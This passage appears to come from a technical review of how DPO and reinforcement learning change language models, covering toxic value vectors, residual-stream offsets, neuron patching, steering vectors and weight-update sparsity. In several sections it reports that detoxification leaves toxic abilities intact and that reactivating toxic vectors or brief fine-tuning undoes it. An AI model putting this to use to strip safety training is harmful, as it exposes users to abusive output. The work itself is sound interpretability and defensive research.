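That threshold is looser than it sounds, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 still differ by about 14% of their length. Lee and colleagues also report an average "norm difference" below 0.00001 for everything except the layer that turns the final residual stream into word scores. If this is the norm of the difference between the old and new weights, the changes were minute, but if it is the difference between their norms, it shows only that the lengths hardly changed. Either way, the update was small and spread throughout the model. Lee and colleagues did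 not measure whether it was sparse or low-rank.

Activations had changed more noticeably. Lee and colleagues recorded the average activation of leading toxic vectors while the models wrote 20 tokens for each of the 1,199 prompts, and it was lower after DPO. They also took 295 prompts that GPT-2 had completed with a particular swear word and converted the residual stream at each layer into word probabilities, as the model normally does only at the end. The swear word's probability rose mainly at certain MLP layers in the original model, and it rose much less after DPO.

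The activation of a neuron is f(x · k_i), so if the key k_i has hardly changed, the residual stream x must have. Lee and colleagues describe this geometrically. Each key has an activation region, the set of residual streams that give its neuron a positive activation:

$$\gamma(k_i) = \{x : f(x \cdot k_i) > 0\}.$$

With GPT-2's activation function, and again ignoring bias terms, this is everything on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. On toxic prompts, the original model's residual stream often falls on the side that activates the toxic vectors. Write δ for the difference between the two models' streams on the same prompt at the point where the stream enters an MLP layer:

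$$\delta = x_{\text{DPO}} - x_{\text{GPT-2}}, \qquad x_{\text{DPO}} \cdot k_i = x_{\text{GPT-2}} \cdot k_i + \delta \cdot k_i.$$

If δ points away from the key, the last term is negative and can move the stream across the boundary. For example, if x · k_i was 0.5 and δ contributes −0.8, the neuron's input becomes −0.3 and its activation falls from about 0.35 to about −0.11, although its key and value vectors are unchanged.

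Lee and colleagues call δ an offset because it is similar from prompt to prompt. They plotted both models' residual streams at layer 19 along the average difference between them. Some separation along that axis is inevitable because the difference defines the axis. It is more informative that the streams for individual prompts moved in a consistent direction and that fewer of them activated vector 770 afterwards. The same pattern appeared at layers 12, 13 and 18, which contain other strongly toxic vectors.

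No single weight has to change much to produce such an offset, because the 19 MLP layers before layer 19, with 77,824 neurons in total, all add to the residual stream.

### Why the value vectors moved in the opposite direction

To find where the offset came from, Lee and colleagues compared its direction with the direction in which each value vector in the earlier layers had moved. Contrary to their expectation, most of the value vectors had moved in the opposite direction, and this pattern grew stronger in the layers just before layer 19.

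The explanation lies in the activation function. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed the function that GPT-2 uses:

$$\text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a large positive input this is close to z. For a negative input it is slightly negative and never falls below about −0.17. The older ReLU function gives exactly zero for every negative input, so an inactive neuron adds nothing to the stream. An inactive GELU neuron still adds a small negative multiple of its value vector.

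For example, suppose a neuron's input is −1, so its activation is −1 × 0.159 = −0.159. Suppose also that the residual stream has only two coordinates and has to move right to avoid a toxic region.

| | Value vector | What the neuron adds to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | (2.000, 1.000) | (−0.318000, −0.159) |
| After DPO | (1.999, 1.000) | (−0.317841, −0.159) |
| Change | 0.001 to the left | 0.000159 to the right |

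Because the neuron's activation was negative, moving its value vector left moved the stream right. One neuron has a negligible effect, but ten thousand like it, about an eighth of the neurons before layer 19, would move the stream by 1.59, even though each value vector changed by less than 0.05%.

Gradient descent makes this reversal likely. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream, so that moving the stream along −g lowers the loss. The gradient with respect to the value vector v_i is then m_i g. A training step with learning rate η changes the vector by −η m_i g, and this changes the neuron's output by

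$$m_i \times (-\eta\, m_i\, g) = -\eta\, m_i^2\, g.$$

The square of the activation m_i is never negative, so the output moves in the helpful direction whatever the sign of m_i. When m_i is negative, the value vector moves opposite to that direction.

In plain gradient descent, the factor m_i² would keep barely active neurons from contributing much. But Lee and colleagues trained with RMSprop, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. The weights of weakly active neurons then change almost as much as those of strongly active ones, which may be why so many inactive neurons contributed.

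Yang and colleagues found that 87% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 medium have a negative activation on average when the model responds to toxic prompts, which supports the explanation of the offset's sign. It is less clear how much of the offset this explains, because Lee and colleagues compared directions but did not measure how much each possible source contributed. Changes in attention or in the keys of earlier neurons could have produced part of the offset.

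### What reactivating the vectors proves

If the toxic vectors still work, reactivating them should bring the toxicity back. Lee and colleagues reactivated a handful of them in the tuned model, without retraining it. The toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, just above the original model's 0.453. Perplexity and F1 stayed at the DPO model's level.

So the vectors kept their old values and could still push the output towards toxic words, and the layers after them still passed that push on. Comparing weights could not have shown that the vectors still had this effect. The result also helps explain why safety training is often easy to undo.

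The intervention does not show that DPO lowered toxicity by avoiding these vectors. Increasing their activation could make the model toxic again even if DPO had lowered toxicity in another way. *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025) reports that, in models without DPO training, amplifying toxic vectors quickly raised toxicity, but suppressing them lowered it by less than 0.08. The intervention also did not return each activation to its old level, so the match between 0.458 and 0.453 may be partly a coincidence.

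A better test of the cause is to give the original model's toxic vectors the activations they have after DPO and measure how far toxicity falls. Yang and colleagues later did this and found that toxic neurons account for only a minority of the reduction.

The phrase "not removed, but rather bypassed" describes the toxic vectors well, since they survive, still work and are less active on the prompts that used to trigger them. Applying it to the model's ability to write toxic text is a larger step, because that ability is not the same thing as the 128 vectors. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) argues that a model can still produce toxic content after its toxic vectors are removed, by combining others. A vector that promotes harmless words when its activation is positive can promote toxic words when its activation is negative. On this view, deleting the toxic vectors would not have removed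 the ability, and finding them intact is only part of the evidence that the ability survived.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tested whether a model still represents toxicity internally after DPO with preferences from a classifier that reads only the text. It measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random toxic example above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Held-out probes dropped to 0.866, and newly trained ones reached only 0.770. The training seems to have made toxicity harder to read from the activations, since new probes should have found the information if DPO had just moved it to a different direction. When the preferences came from a probe instead, both held-out and newly trained probes stayed above 0.92. How much of the representation survives evidently depends on the training signal, and "bypassed" may be too strong a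 word for some DPO runs.

More recent work has mostly kept the broader reading. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) takes the GPT-2 result as a sign that alignment may reduce toxic behaviour without fully removing the capability. It first tried to remove toxicity by pushing a model's activations on unwanted text towards a fixed vector. This worked poorly, which the paper attributes to toxicity being spread across layers, and it then used an objective that covers several layers at once. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) takes up a question Lee and colleagues left open, whether training could eliminate toxic regions instead of steering around them. It trains on matched toxic and harmless texts, aiming to erase the toxic features, and tests the result against an attacker who also has the original model.

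### Llama 2 took a different route

The published version repeats the experiment on Llama-2-7B. DPO lowered its toxicity score from 0.359 to 0.138, and again every parameter kept a cosine similarity above 0.99. Perplexity rose by about 8%, as in GPT-2, but F1 fell from 0.227 to 0.194, so the training degraded this model more than GPT-2. Subtracting a single toxic value vector instead lowered toxicity to 0.171 and left F1 at 0.225.

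The offset did not reappear. Llama 2 uses gated layers, in which two numbers multiplied together set the strength of each value vector:

$$m_i = f(a_i \cdot x)\,(b_i \cdot x).$$

The first factor acts as a gate because a value near zero blocks the neuron regardless of the second. After DPO, both factors were smaller for the leading toxic vectors. Unlike in GPT-2, however, Lee and colleagues did not see earlier value vectors shift in a way that moved the residual stream out of toxic regions.

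The paper describes the toxic vectors as "turned off" by the gates, which locates the drop in activation but does not explain it. A gate depends only on a_i and x, so one or both must have changed, and the paper does not trace which. Reactivating the vectors also restored toxicity less fully than in GPT-2. Depending on the method, toxicity rose back to 0.217 or 0.244, recovering between a third and a half of what DPO had removed. Either something besides the lower activation of those vectors was keeping the score down, or the intervention was too weak to undo it. Toxic vectors therefore survive DPO in both models, but the offset has so far been shown only in GPT-2.

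### Why the change was spread so thinly

In the small transformers that Jain and colleagues studied, the changes from fine-tuning were often in late layers. DPO instead spread many tiny changes over all of GPT-2's layers, and Lee and colleagues conjecture that this is because its KL-divergence penalty discourages any weight from moving far. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so it may be freer to make large changes in a few places.

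This is plausible, but they did not test it. DPO's loss includes the restraint, which acts on outputs rather than weights. It could favour small weight changes indirectly, since a large change to one component is likely to disturb outputs unrelated to toxicity. Yang and colleagues, who added an explicit KL penalty to their DPO runs, also name the restraint as the likely reason that value vectors barely moved. Neither study reports a comparison run without it.

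Other features of the training could have had the same effect. RMSprop moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, and the learning rate was one millionth, so even 1,500 updates in the same direction would change a weight by only about 0.0015. The preferred continuations were GPT-2's own, so the model had little to learn. Gradient descent also normally adjusts every layer that affects the loss, with or without a penalty. Training on the same pairs while varying β and the learning rate separately would help distinguish these explanations.

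## Many small neuron shifts after DPO in larger models

Reactivating GPT-2's toxic vectors made the tuned model produce abusive text again, but this didn't show how much of DPO's effect came from reducing their activation. Yang and colleagues, including Lee, the first author of the earlier study, measured this in GPT-2 medium and three newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They found that toxic neurons account for at most a quarter of the reduction in toxicity, and attributed the rest to slight shifts in a very large number of other neurons.

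Other researchers describe the result of DPO more simply, as a single fixed vector added to the model's activations. Both descriptions may be partly right, because scattered changes in many neurons can add up to a similar shift for every prompt.

### Patching the toxic neurons

Yang and colleagues trained each model on Lee and colleagues' preference pairs. They looked for toxic neurons the same way Lee and colleagues did, but took the 256 closest to each model's probe instead of 128.

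They then patched the original model by fixing each of these neurons at its average activation in the DPO model. If DPO worked by lowering these neurons' activations, the patched model should be about as harmless as the DPO model.

In GPT-2, the patch lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO lowered it to 0.210. The toxic neurons therefore account for 0.080 of the 0.335 drop, or 24%. The table gives the scores for all four models and the results of two further tests described below.

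| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's drop | 24% | 3% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Four neuron groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Activations edited by 1% | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

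Mistral's share is slightly uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives its score after DPO as 0.221, which would make the share 18%. Under a stricter definition, a neuron is toxic only if at least one of the ten words its value vector promotes most is toxic. Only 59 neurons in GPT-2 and 3 in Gemma meet this definition. Patching these neurons accounts for 20% of the drop in GPT-2 and less than 2% in each of the newer models.

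The 256 neurons are only 0.26% of GPT-2's total, so 24% of the effect is a large share for them. Lee and colleagues had found neurons that matter far more than average, but most of the effect comes from elsewhere in the model. The patch is also crude, since it holds a neuron at the same value for every token, whereas after DPO its value still varies with the text. A patched neuron can no longer become active when a swear word would fit, so if anything, the test probably overstates the toxic neurons' share.

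### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues estimated how much every neuron adds to toxicity. Write w for the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. A neuron adds m_i v_i to the residual stream, so it contributes m_i (v_i · w) along the toxic direction. The value vectors hardly moved in any of the four models, keeping a cosine similarity of 0.99 to their original values, even though the learning rate was ten times the one Lee and colleagues had used. The amount by which DPO lowered a neuron's contribution is therefore approximately

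$$\Delta_i \approx \big(m_i^{\text{before}} - m_i^{\text{after}}\big)\,(v_i \cdot w).$$

A neuron can lower its contribution in four ways, depending on whether its value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. The last four columns show how the neurons with lowered contributions divide among these four groups.

| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Change that lowers toxicity | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
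|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards toxicity | positive | falls | 6.9% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| towards toxicity | negative | becomes more negative | 39.1% | 24.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| away from toxicity | positive | rises | 3.2% | 24.6% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| away from toxicity | negative | moves up towards zero or beyond | 50.9% | 25.5% | 28.6% | 29.8% |

The bottom row is the least intuitive. A neuron with v_i · w = −1 and an activation of −0.15 adds 0.15 in the toxic direction, because the negative activation reverses its anti-toxic value vector. If DPO moves the activation to −0.10, the neuron adds only 0.10. In GPT-2, one of the most anti-toxic value vectors promotes "maniac" and "thug" when its sign is reversed.

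Lee and colleagues considered only the neurons in the top row. These are a small minority in GPT-2 because most of its neurons have negative activations. In the newer models, about half of the activations are negative and the groups are closer in size.

After DPO, the contribution to toxicity fell in 58% of GPT-2's neurons and in 52% or 53% of the neurons in the other models, and it rose in the rest. Yang and colleagues describe this as a balance between opposing effects, but a simpler explanation also fits, since random changes to each activation would move about half of the neurons each way. The correlation between a neuron's shift and its similarity to the probe was almost zero, between 0.001 and 0.004, and Yang and colleagues call the shifts largely random in an appendix. The net reduction may come from a slight bias toward lower toxicity among shifts that are mostly irrelevant to it.

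The directions of change in the table also follow from how the groups are defined. A neuron is in a group only if its contribution fell, so the sign of v_i · w determines whether its activation rose or fell.

Yang and colleagues set each neuron in the four groups to its average activation in the DPO model. Toxicity fell below the DPO model's score in GPT-2 and Mistral, and came close to it in Llama and Gemma. When they instead patched the neurons whose contribution had risen, toxicity increased in every model, reaching 0.853 in GPT-2, although GPT-2's perplexity also rose about twentyfold. The probe's direction evidently predicts how these neurons affect the output.

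Beating DPO this way is easier than it sounds, because the patch covers more than half of the neurons in each model and includes only those that had moved in the helpful direction. Yang and colleagues left out the ones that partly cancel them. Even so, the patch reproduced only 85% of DPO's reduction in Llama and 94% in Gemma. Changes in attention, or in how neurons respond to particular tokens, could account for the rest. The patched models also scored lower than the DPO models on F1.

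Each group's contribution is hard to isolate because the effect of patching one group depends on what else is patched. In Mistral, patching the top group alone, about 70,000 neurons, lowered the toxicity score only to 0.502, a smaller reduction than from patching the 256 toxic neurons. Patching the bottom group as well lowered it to 0.307.

### Imitating DPO without training

Yang and colleagues also tried to reproduce DPO's effect without using the tuned model at all. They changed each selected activation by a small fraction α of its size:

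$$m_i \rightarrow \begin{cases} m_i - \alpha\,|m_i| & \text{if } v_i \cdot w > 0,\\ m_i + \alpha\,|m_i| & \text{if } v_i \cdot w < 0. \end{cases}$$

Setting α to 1% for the 55% of neurons in each group most similar to the probe reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models. Perplexity stayed lower than in the DPO models, but F1 fell. In Llama, F1 dropped from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

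The method works fairly well even without a probe. Yang and colleagues replaced the probe with the difference between the average embeddings of five swear words or insults and five friendly words such as "hello" and "peace". Editing 60% of the neurons along this direction beat DPO in Gemma and Mistral but not in GPT-2 or Llama.

Changes of 1% are enough because they all push the same way. If 50,000 neurons each move the residual stream by one unit, the total is 50,000 units when they all push in the same direction, but typically only a little over 200 when the signs are random. DPO moved nearly half of the neurons the wrong way, so the edit reproduces DPO's result more closely than its method. The edit still shows that small shifts across a whole network can make a model much less toxic without changing its weights.

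### What is left of "bypassed, not removed"

DPO did not remove the value vectors that promote toxic words, which stayed almost unchanged in all four models. But it did not work mainly by bypassing them either, since reducing the toxic neurons' activations produces at most a quarter of DPO's effect.

Yang and colleagues infer that the harmful abilities are still there, only "thinly masked", and that small disruptions anywhere in the network could bring them back. They did not test this by attacking the tuned models. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* describes such attacks, in which researchers fine-tuned detoxified models again on either ten toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones. The attacks easily undid detoxification by DPO and similar methods. Ten examples are too few to teach a model abusive writing from scratch, so the ability had very probably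 survived.

DPO runs that make toxicity harder to read from the activations may also reduce toxic output more. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, the one run that had this effect cut the rate of toxic output from 23% to 11%, while the others cut it to 14% or 15%.

### The gap between two tokens

The steering account of DPO starts from the output layer, which the model uses to choose its next token. The algebra of this layer suggests that DPO might produce something like a steering vector, which is a fixed vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

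Let h be the model's final hidden state for a prompt x, and let e_y be the output vector of token y. The token's score is h · e_y, and the model turns the scores into probabilities with

$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = h\cdot e_y - \log \sum_{y'} \exp(h\cdot e_{y'}).$$

The second term runs over the whole vocabulary, so it is the same for every candidate token. It cancels when one compares two tokens a and b:

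$$\log \pi(a\mid x) - \log \pi(b\mid x) = h\cdot(e_a - e_b) = h\cdot v.$$

The gap is therefore linear in the hidden state. Raising h · v by 1 multiplies the odds of a over b by about 2.7 for any prompt.

Now suppose that a preference pair consists of just these two tokens, with a preferred. Writing c for the same gap in the reference model, the DPO loss is −log σ(β[h · v − c]), and its gradient with respect to the hidden state is

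$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,[h\cdot v - c]\big)\,v.$$

The coefficient of v is a negative number. If one could adjust h directly, gradient descent would always move it along v, the difference between the two output vectors, and the prompt would affect only the size of the step.

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) gives the full derivation and explains its limits. The cancellation follows from the form of the output layer, not from anything the model has learned. It therefore holds before and after any kind of training and cannot be evidence of what DPO did. It also concerns only one pair of tokens. Other pairs have different output vectors, and the algebra does not require the difference between the vectors in each pair to point in the same direction.

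For answers longer than one token, the formula is exact only at the position where the two answers first diverge. After that, the model processes two different texts, so the hidden states differ and the second term no longer cancels. Training also changes weights rather than moving h directly, and a weight change can shift h differently for each prompt. Whether the shifts agree across prompts has to be measured.

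### A shared direction across prompts

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, measured how DPO changes the final hidden state of Llama-2-7B. They trained the model on two datasets of human preferences about assistant conversations, keeping the token embeddings fixed. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the original model's final hidden state from the tuned model's. The cosine similarity between each of these shifts and their average was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96.

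They also arranged the shifts as the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values. The second singular value was typically less than a tenth of the first, so one direction dominated the shifts.

Raina and colleagues ran two interventions to test what such directions do. In the first, they moved the original model's hidden states along the difference between preferred and rejected output vectors. An automated judge rated the answers as better aligned and toxicity fell, but moving the states further made the text drift away from the prompt. In the second, they subtracted the average shift from the tuned model's hidden states. The effects of DPO faded steadily as they subtracted more, and at full strength the model behaved almost as it had before DPO.

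The similarities of 0.92 to 0.96 are good evidence that DPO moved the final hidden states in a common direction, much like the offset in GPT-2. They are weaker evidence for the derivation, because they concern the average shift, while the algebra concerns the difference between two tokens' output vectors. The paper uses the same symbol for these two different vectors.

At a cosine similarity of 0.94, the part of each shift outside the common direction is about a third as long as the whole shift. If the second singular value is below a tenth of the first, and the shifts are of similar length, that part must span at least a dozen or so other directions. It could contain much of what DPO changed for particular prompts. Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches models to behave well without believing in the values they express, but they measured hidden states and outputs and did not test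 beliefs.

A shared shift in activations also does not imply a low-rank weight update. Small changes to weights all over the network can produce the same final shift, as they did in GPT-2. Conversely, a rank-1 update to a matrix always changes its output along one line, but the size and sign of the change depend on the input. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image and video generators, keeping only a rank-1 part of the reinforcement-learning update preserved 43% of the gain in one model and 63% in another. Steering vectors fitted to the same models recovered more.

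Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put both kinds of change into one formula. If a layer computes Wx + b, the altered layer computes

$$(W + m\,\Delta W)\,x + (b + m\,\Delta b),$$

where m sets the strength of the change. A steering vector alters only b, LoRA alters only W, and ordinary fine-tuning can alter both. Xu and colleagues trained all three kinds of change in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, using objectives other than DPO, and then varied m. The log-odds of the favored kind of answer rose in a straight line only while m was small. After that the curves bent and flattened. The ability to produce a coherent, relevant answer was greatest near m = 0 and declined as the change grew stronger. A linear picture of steering is therefore reasonable only for fairly small shifts, which fits the decline in quality that Raina and colleagues saw.

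Other comparisons suggest that one direction is not enough to reproduce DPO's effect. Yang and colleagues subtracted the toxicity probe from the last residual stream, at strengths chosen to preserve text quality. This reduced toxicity less than DPO did in all four models, though the probe may not have been the best direction to subtract. Jafari and colleagues trained low-rank adapters with DPO on many concepts at once, and the resulting shifts agreed closely with a standard steering vector for some concepts and much less for others.

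### Rebuilding preference tuning from sparse features

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, compared a fixed vector with one that a small network chooses for each token. They also built their method so they could see which concepts the training used.

Ferrao and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as dashes in text or the beginnings of paragraphs. The researchers froze the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and trained only an adapter at layer 12, which selects features to strengthen or weaken based on the current activation.

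They trained it with SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers. SimPO uses no reference model or KL penalty. The training pairs came from UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instructions and ranked answers.

In the 2B model, the adapter lowered the preference loss from 6.99 to 2.58, close to the 2.19 that SimPO reached by training all the weights. The best fixed vector lowered it only to 5.39, achieving about a third of the improvement from full training. Ferrao and colleagues computed that vector as the average difference between activations on preferred and rejected answers, so a vector trained to minimise the loss might have done better. But a probe at the same layer distinguished preferred from rejected answers with only 55% accuracy, which suggests that no single direction separated them well.

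The adapter steered an average of 95 features per token in the 2B model and 58 in the 9B model. Ferrao and colleagues show that, for a given input, it affects the next layer in the same way as a weight update whose rank is at most the number of steered features. The adapter therefore used dozens of directions even at a single layer, and these could differ from token to token.

Ferrao and colleagues had a language model classify these features by their descriptions. "Style" covered punctuation, lists, headings and length, while "alignment" covered ethics, honesty, harm, refusals and similar concepts. The adapter raised the proportion of active features related to style by 155% in the 2B model and 256% in the 9B model, and lowered the proportion related to alignment by 44% and 54%, respectively.

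They then switched off the adapter's control over each category and measured the preference loss again.

| Features the adapter could steer | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| All except alignment | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| All except style | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| All except both | 5.45 | 4.10 |
| None (original model) | 6.99 | 6.09 |

In the 2B model, most of the improvement depended on style features and almost none on alignment features. The difference was smaller in the 9B model. Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment in the 2B model and five to six times as much in the 9B model. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with a human's, but a conservative correction for false positives still left ratios of about 22 for the 2B model and 3 for the 9B model.

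These results apply more to the adapter than to preference tuning in general, because the adapter badly damaged the models. The 9B model's win rate, as judged by another language model, fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 76% to zero. Training all the weights with SimPO preserved the 9B model's mathematical ability but ruined the 2B model's. Some of the 2B adapter's answers ran words together. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed style features to extremes because no KL penalty restrained it.

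They also trained new adapters that could not use the style features. The loss fell only to 3.90 in the 2B model, but in the 9B model it fell to 2.62, hardly worse than before, so the larger model's first adapter had relied on style features even though it could have reached nearly the same loss without them. With the new adapters, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, rose from 56.1 to 60.1 in the 2B model and from 62.1 to 62.8 in the 9B model.

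## The finding that reinforcement learning changes 5 to 30 percent of weights

Mukherjee and colleagues counted changed weights in published models, whereas the DPO studies described so far measured neurons, activations and hidden states. They found that preference tuning and reinforcement learning changed 5% to 30% of the weights, while SFT changed at least 85%. They concluded that reinforcement learning trains a small subnetwork, and that training only this subnetwork almost reproduces the fully trained model.

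In later measurements, too, SFT usually changes more weights than reinforcement learning. But the percentages depend on the optimizer, the learning rate and the test used to decide whether a weight has changed. A random set of weights can also sometimes replace the subnetwork.

### Counting unchanged weights

The measure of update sparsity counts a weight as unchanged if one stage of training moved it by no more than a set tolerance, normally 0.00001.

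Mukherjee and colleagues use "reinforcement learning" broadly. Of their seven algorithms, only GRPO, PPO and PRIME sample new answers from the model as it trains. PPO is an older algorithm related to GRPO, and PRIME also rewards intermediate steps. The other four, DPO, SimPO, KTO and ORPO, learn from a fixed set of answers. KTO needs only a good or bad label for each answer, and ORPO combines imitation and preference learning in a single stage.

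The table shows the share of weights that stayed the same under two tolerances. The smaller one amounts to a test for exact equality.

| Method | Model after training | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Tulu 3 8B | 76.0% | 81.4% |
| DPO | Tulu 3 70B | 87.6% | 95.2% |
| KTO | Eurus 7B | 71.8% | 96.0% |
| SimPO | Llama 3 8B | 79.5% | 86.5% |
| ORPO | Mistral-ORPO-beta | 73.2% | 76.9% |
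| ORPO | Mistral-ORPO-alpha | 50.4% | 53.2% |
| PPO | Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 52.5% | 80.8% |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| GRPO | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | not reported | 86.0% |
| PRIME | Eurus-2 7B | 75.3% | 77.0% |

Mukherjee and colleagues report that reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of weights unchanged. This range excludes Mistral-ORPO-alpha, which appears only in their appendix and had 53% of its weights unchanged. For SFT, they compared three pairs of models (the Tulu 3 models at both sizes and Eurus-2 7B) and found only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

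For some models, the share of weights counted as changed depends heavily on the tolerance. In Math-Shepherd, 19% of the weights changed by more than 0.00001, but 48% changed by more than a thousandth of that. In DeepSeekMath, the two shares are almost the same. Across the twelve models in the appendix, 12% to 50% of the weights changed by more than the smaller tolerance.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) replaces the fixed tolerance of 0.00001 with a test that allows for the size of each weight. By that test, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, while SFT typically left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) keeps the fixed tolerance and also reports fewer changes from reinforcement learning than from SFT. The finding that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than SFT is therefore more reliable than the figure of 5% to 30%.

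Training may also have acted on weights that are counted as unchanged. In a PRIME run with 21 saved checkpoints, about 72% of the weights never showed a change, 8% changed and later returned to their starting values, and 20% ended up different. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Do We Need Adam?* that the gradients would be very unlikely to be sparse with unlimited numerical precision. Most of the 72% therefore probably received updates too small to survive rounding.

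### Spread over every matrix and nearly full-rank

The changes were spread throughout the network rather than localized. In the DPO and PRIME models that Mukherjee and colleagues broke down by layer, nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights. The one exception was layer normalization, a small set of weights that rescale the residual stream, which hardly changed.

In the four models measured, the average update matrix had 99.2% to 99.8% of the highest possible rank, so the updates were not low-rank in the strict sense. The researchers infer that reinforcement learning changes a small set of weights that can still span almost the whole space available to each matrix.

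The nearly full rank of these updates is less remarkable than it sounds. If training changes 20% of the entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, each row has about 800 changed entries, mostly in different positions from those in other rows. One row of changes is then almost never an exact linear combination of the others, so scattered changes have nearly full rank regardless of how they affect the model's behavior.

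Altaf points out that Mukherjee and colleagues do not state the tolerance they used to count rank, and even pure noise scores close to 100% on a similar count. Rounding error can also raise the rank. In OLMo 2 1B, only 13% of the directions in the DPO update and 3% of those in the reinforcement-learning update were stronger than rounding alone could produce. The high ranks show that the updates were not confined to a few directions, but a few directions could still hold much of their strength.

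### Retraining only the subnetwork

Mukherjee and colleagues next tested whether training only the changed weights would match full training. Starting again from the original model, they froze every weight that full training had left unchanged and trained the rest on the same data with the same settings. They did this once with DPO and once with PRIME.

The partly frozen models scored at least as well as the fully trained ones. With DPO, they averaged 41.9 on five reasoning tests, compared with 40.3 for full training. With PRIME, they solved 72.2% of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, compared with 69.8%. The second gap is only 12 problems, so chance could easily explain it.

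The stronger claim is that the two procedures produce nearly the same model. At a tolerance of 0.00001, 94.0% of the weights matched in the DPO experiment and 90.5% in the PRIME experiment. At 0.0001, all the weights matched in both experiments.

Most of this agreement is automatic, because the researchers froze the weights that full training had left at their starting values. Any mismatch must therefore be among the weights they retrained. If their runs were about as sparse as the public models trained with the same methods, the subnetwork held about 19% of the weights for DPO and 23% for PRIME. The mismatches, 6.0% and 9.5% of all weights, would then make up about a third of the DPO subnetwork and two fifths of the PRIME subnetwork.

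To interpret the perfect match at a tolerance of 0.0001, we also need to know how many of the *untuned* model's weights match the fully trained model's at that tolerance. Mukherjee and colleagues do not report this. Their table of tolerances goes no higher than 0.00001, where the untuned starting points of the public DPO and PRIME models already match the trained versions in 81% and 77% of weights.

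A tolerance ten times larger, 0.0001, would raise these figures, though it is hard to say by how much. Going from 0.000001 to 0.00001 raised the matching share from 73% to 96% in the KTO model but only from 76% to 81% in Tulu 3 8B. Both retraining experiments used a learning rate of 0.0000005, and AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. A weight would need about 200 full-sized steps in the same direction to move 0.0001. Most weights in the untuned model would therefore probably count as matching, although rounding can turn a smaller shift in a large weight into a stored gap above 0.0001. Because the untuned model could nearly pass this test, passing it would be weak evidence that retraining recovered the same solution.

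### Other sets of weights

The retraining experiment did not compare the subnetwork with a randomly chosen one, so it shows that the changed weights are sufficient but not that they work better than a random selection would.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, added this control for on-policy distillation, in which a small "student" model writes answers and a "teacher" model gives feedback on every token. They tested a 1.5-billion-weight student on two years of AIME problems. It averaged about 27% before training and 35.5% after full training. Training only the subnetwork found by full training reached 35.1%. Training only a random set of weights of the same size reached 32.9%, so the random set still produced most of the gain.

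The choice of which weights to train can matter much more when fewer are trained. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with reinforcement learning and selected weights before training by their diagonal Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in each weight affects the probabilities of the model's own answers. They used the same learning rate in every run. The model solved 22.7% of MATH-500 problems before reinforcement learning and 56.4% after training all its weights.

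| Share of weights trained | Random weights | Most sensitive weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23.9% | 51.4% |
| 1% | 31.1% | 55.0% |
| 5% | 47.6% | 56.0% |

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, found that training a random 1% of weights was enough to match full reinforcement learning in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They tried 20 random sets on the larger model, and nearly all of them did as well as full training or better. Any two sets shared only about 0.5% of their combined weights.

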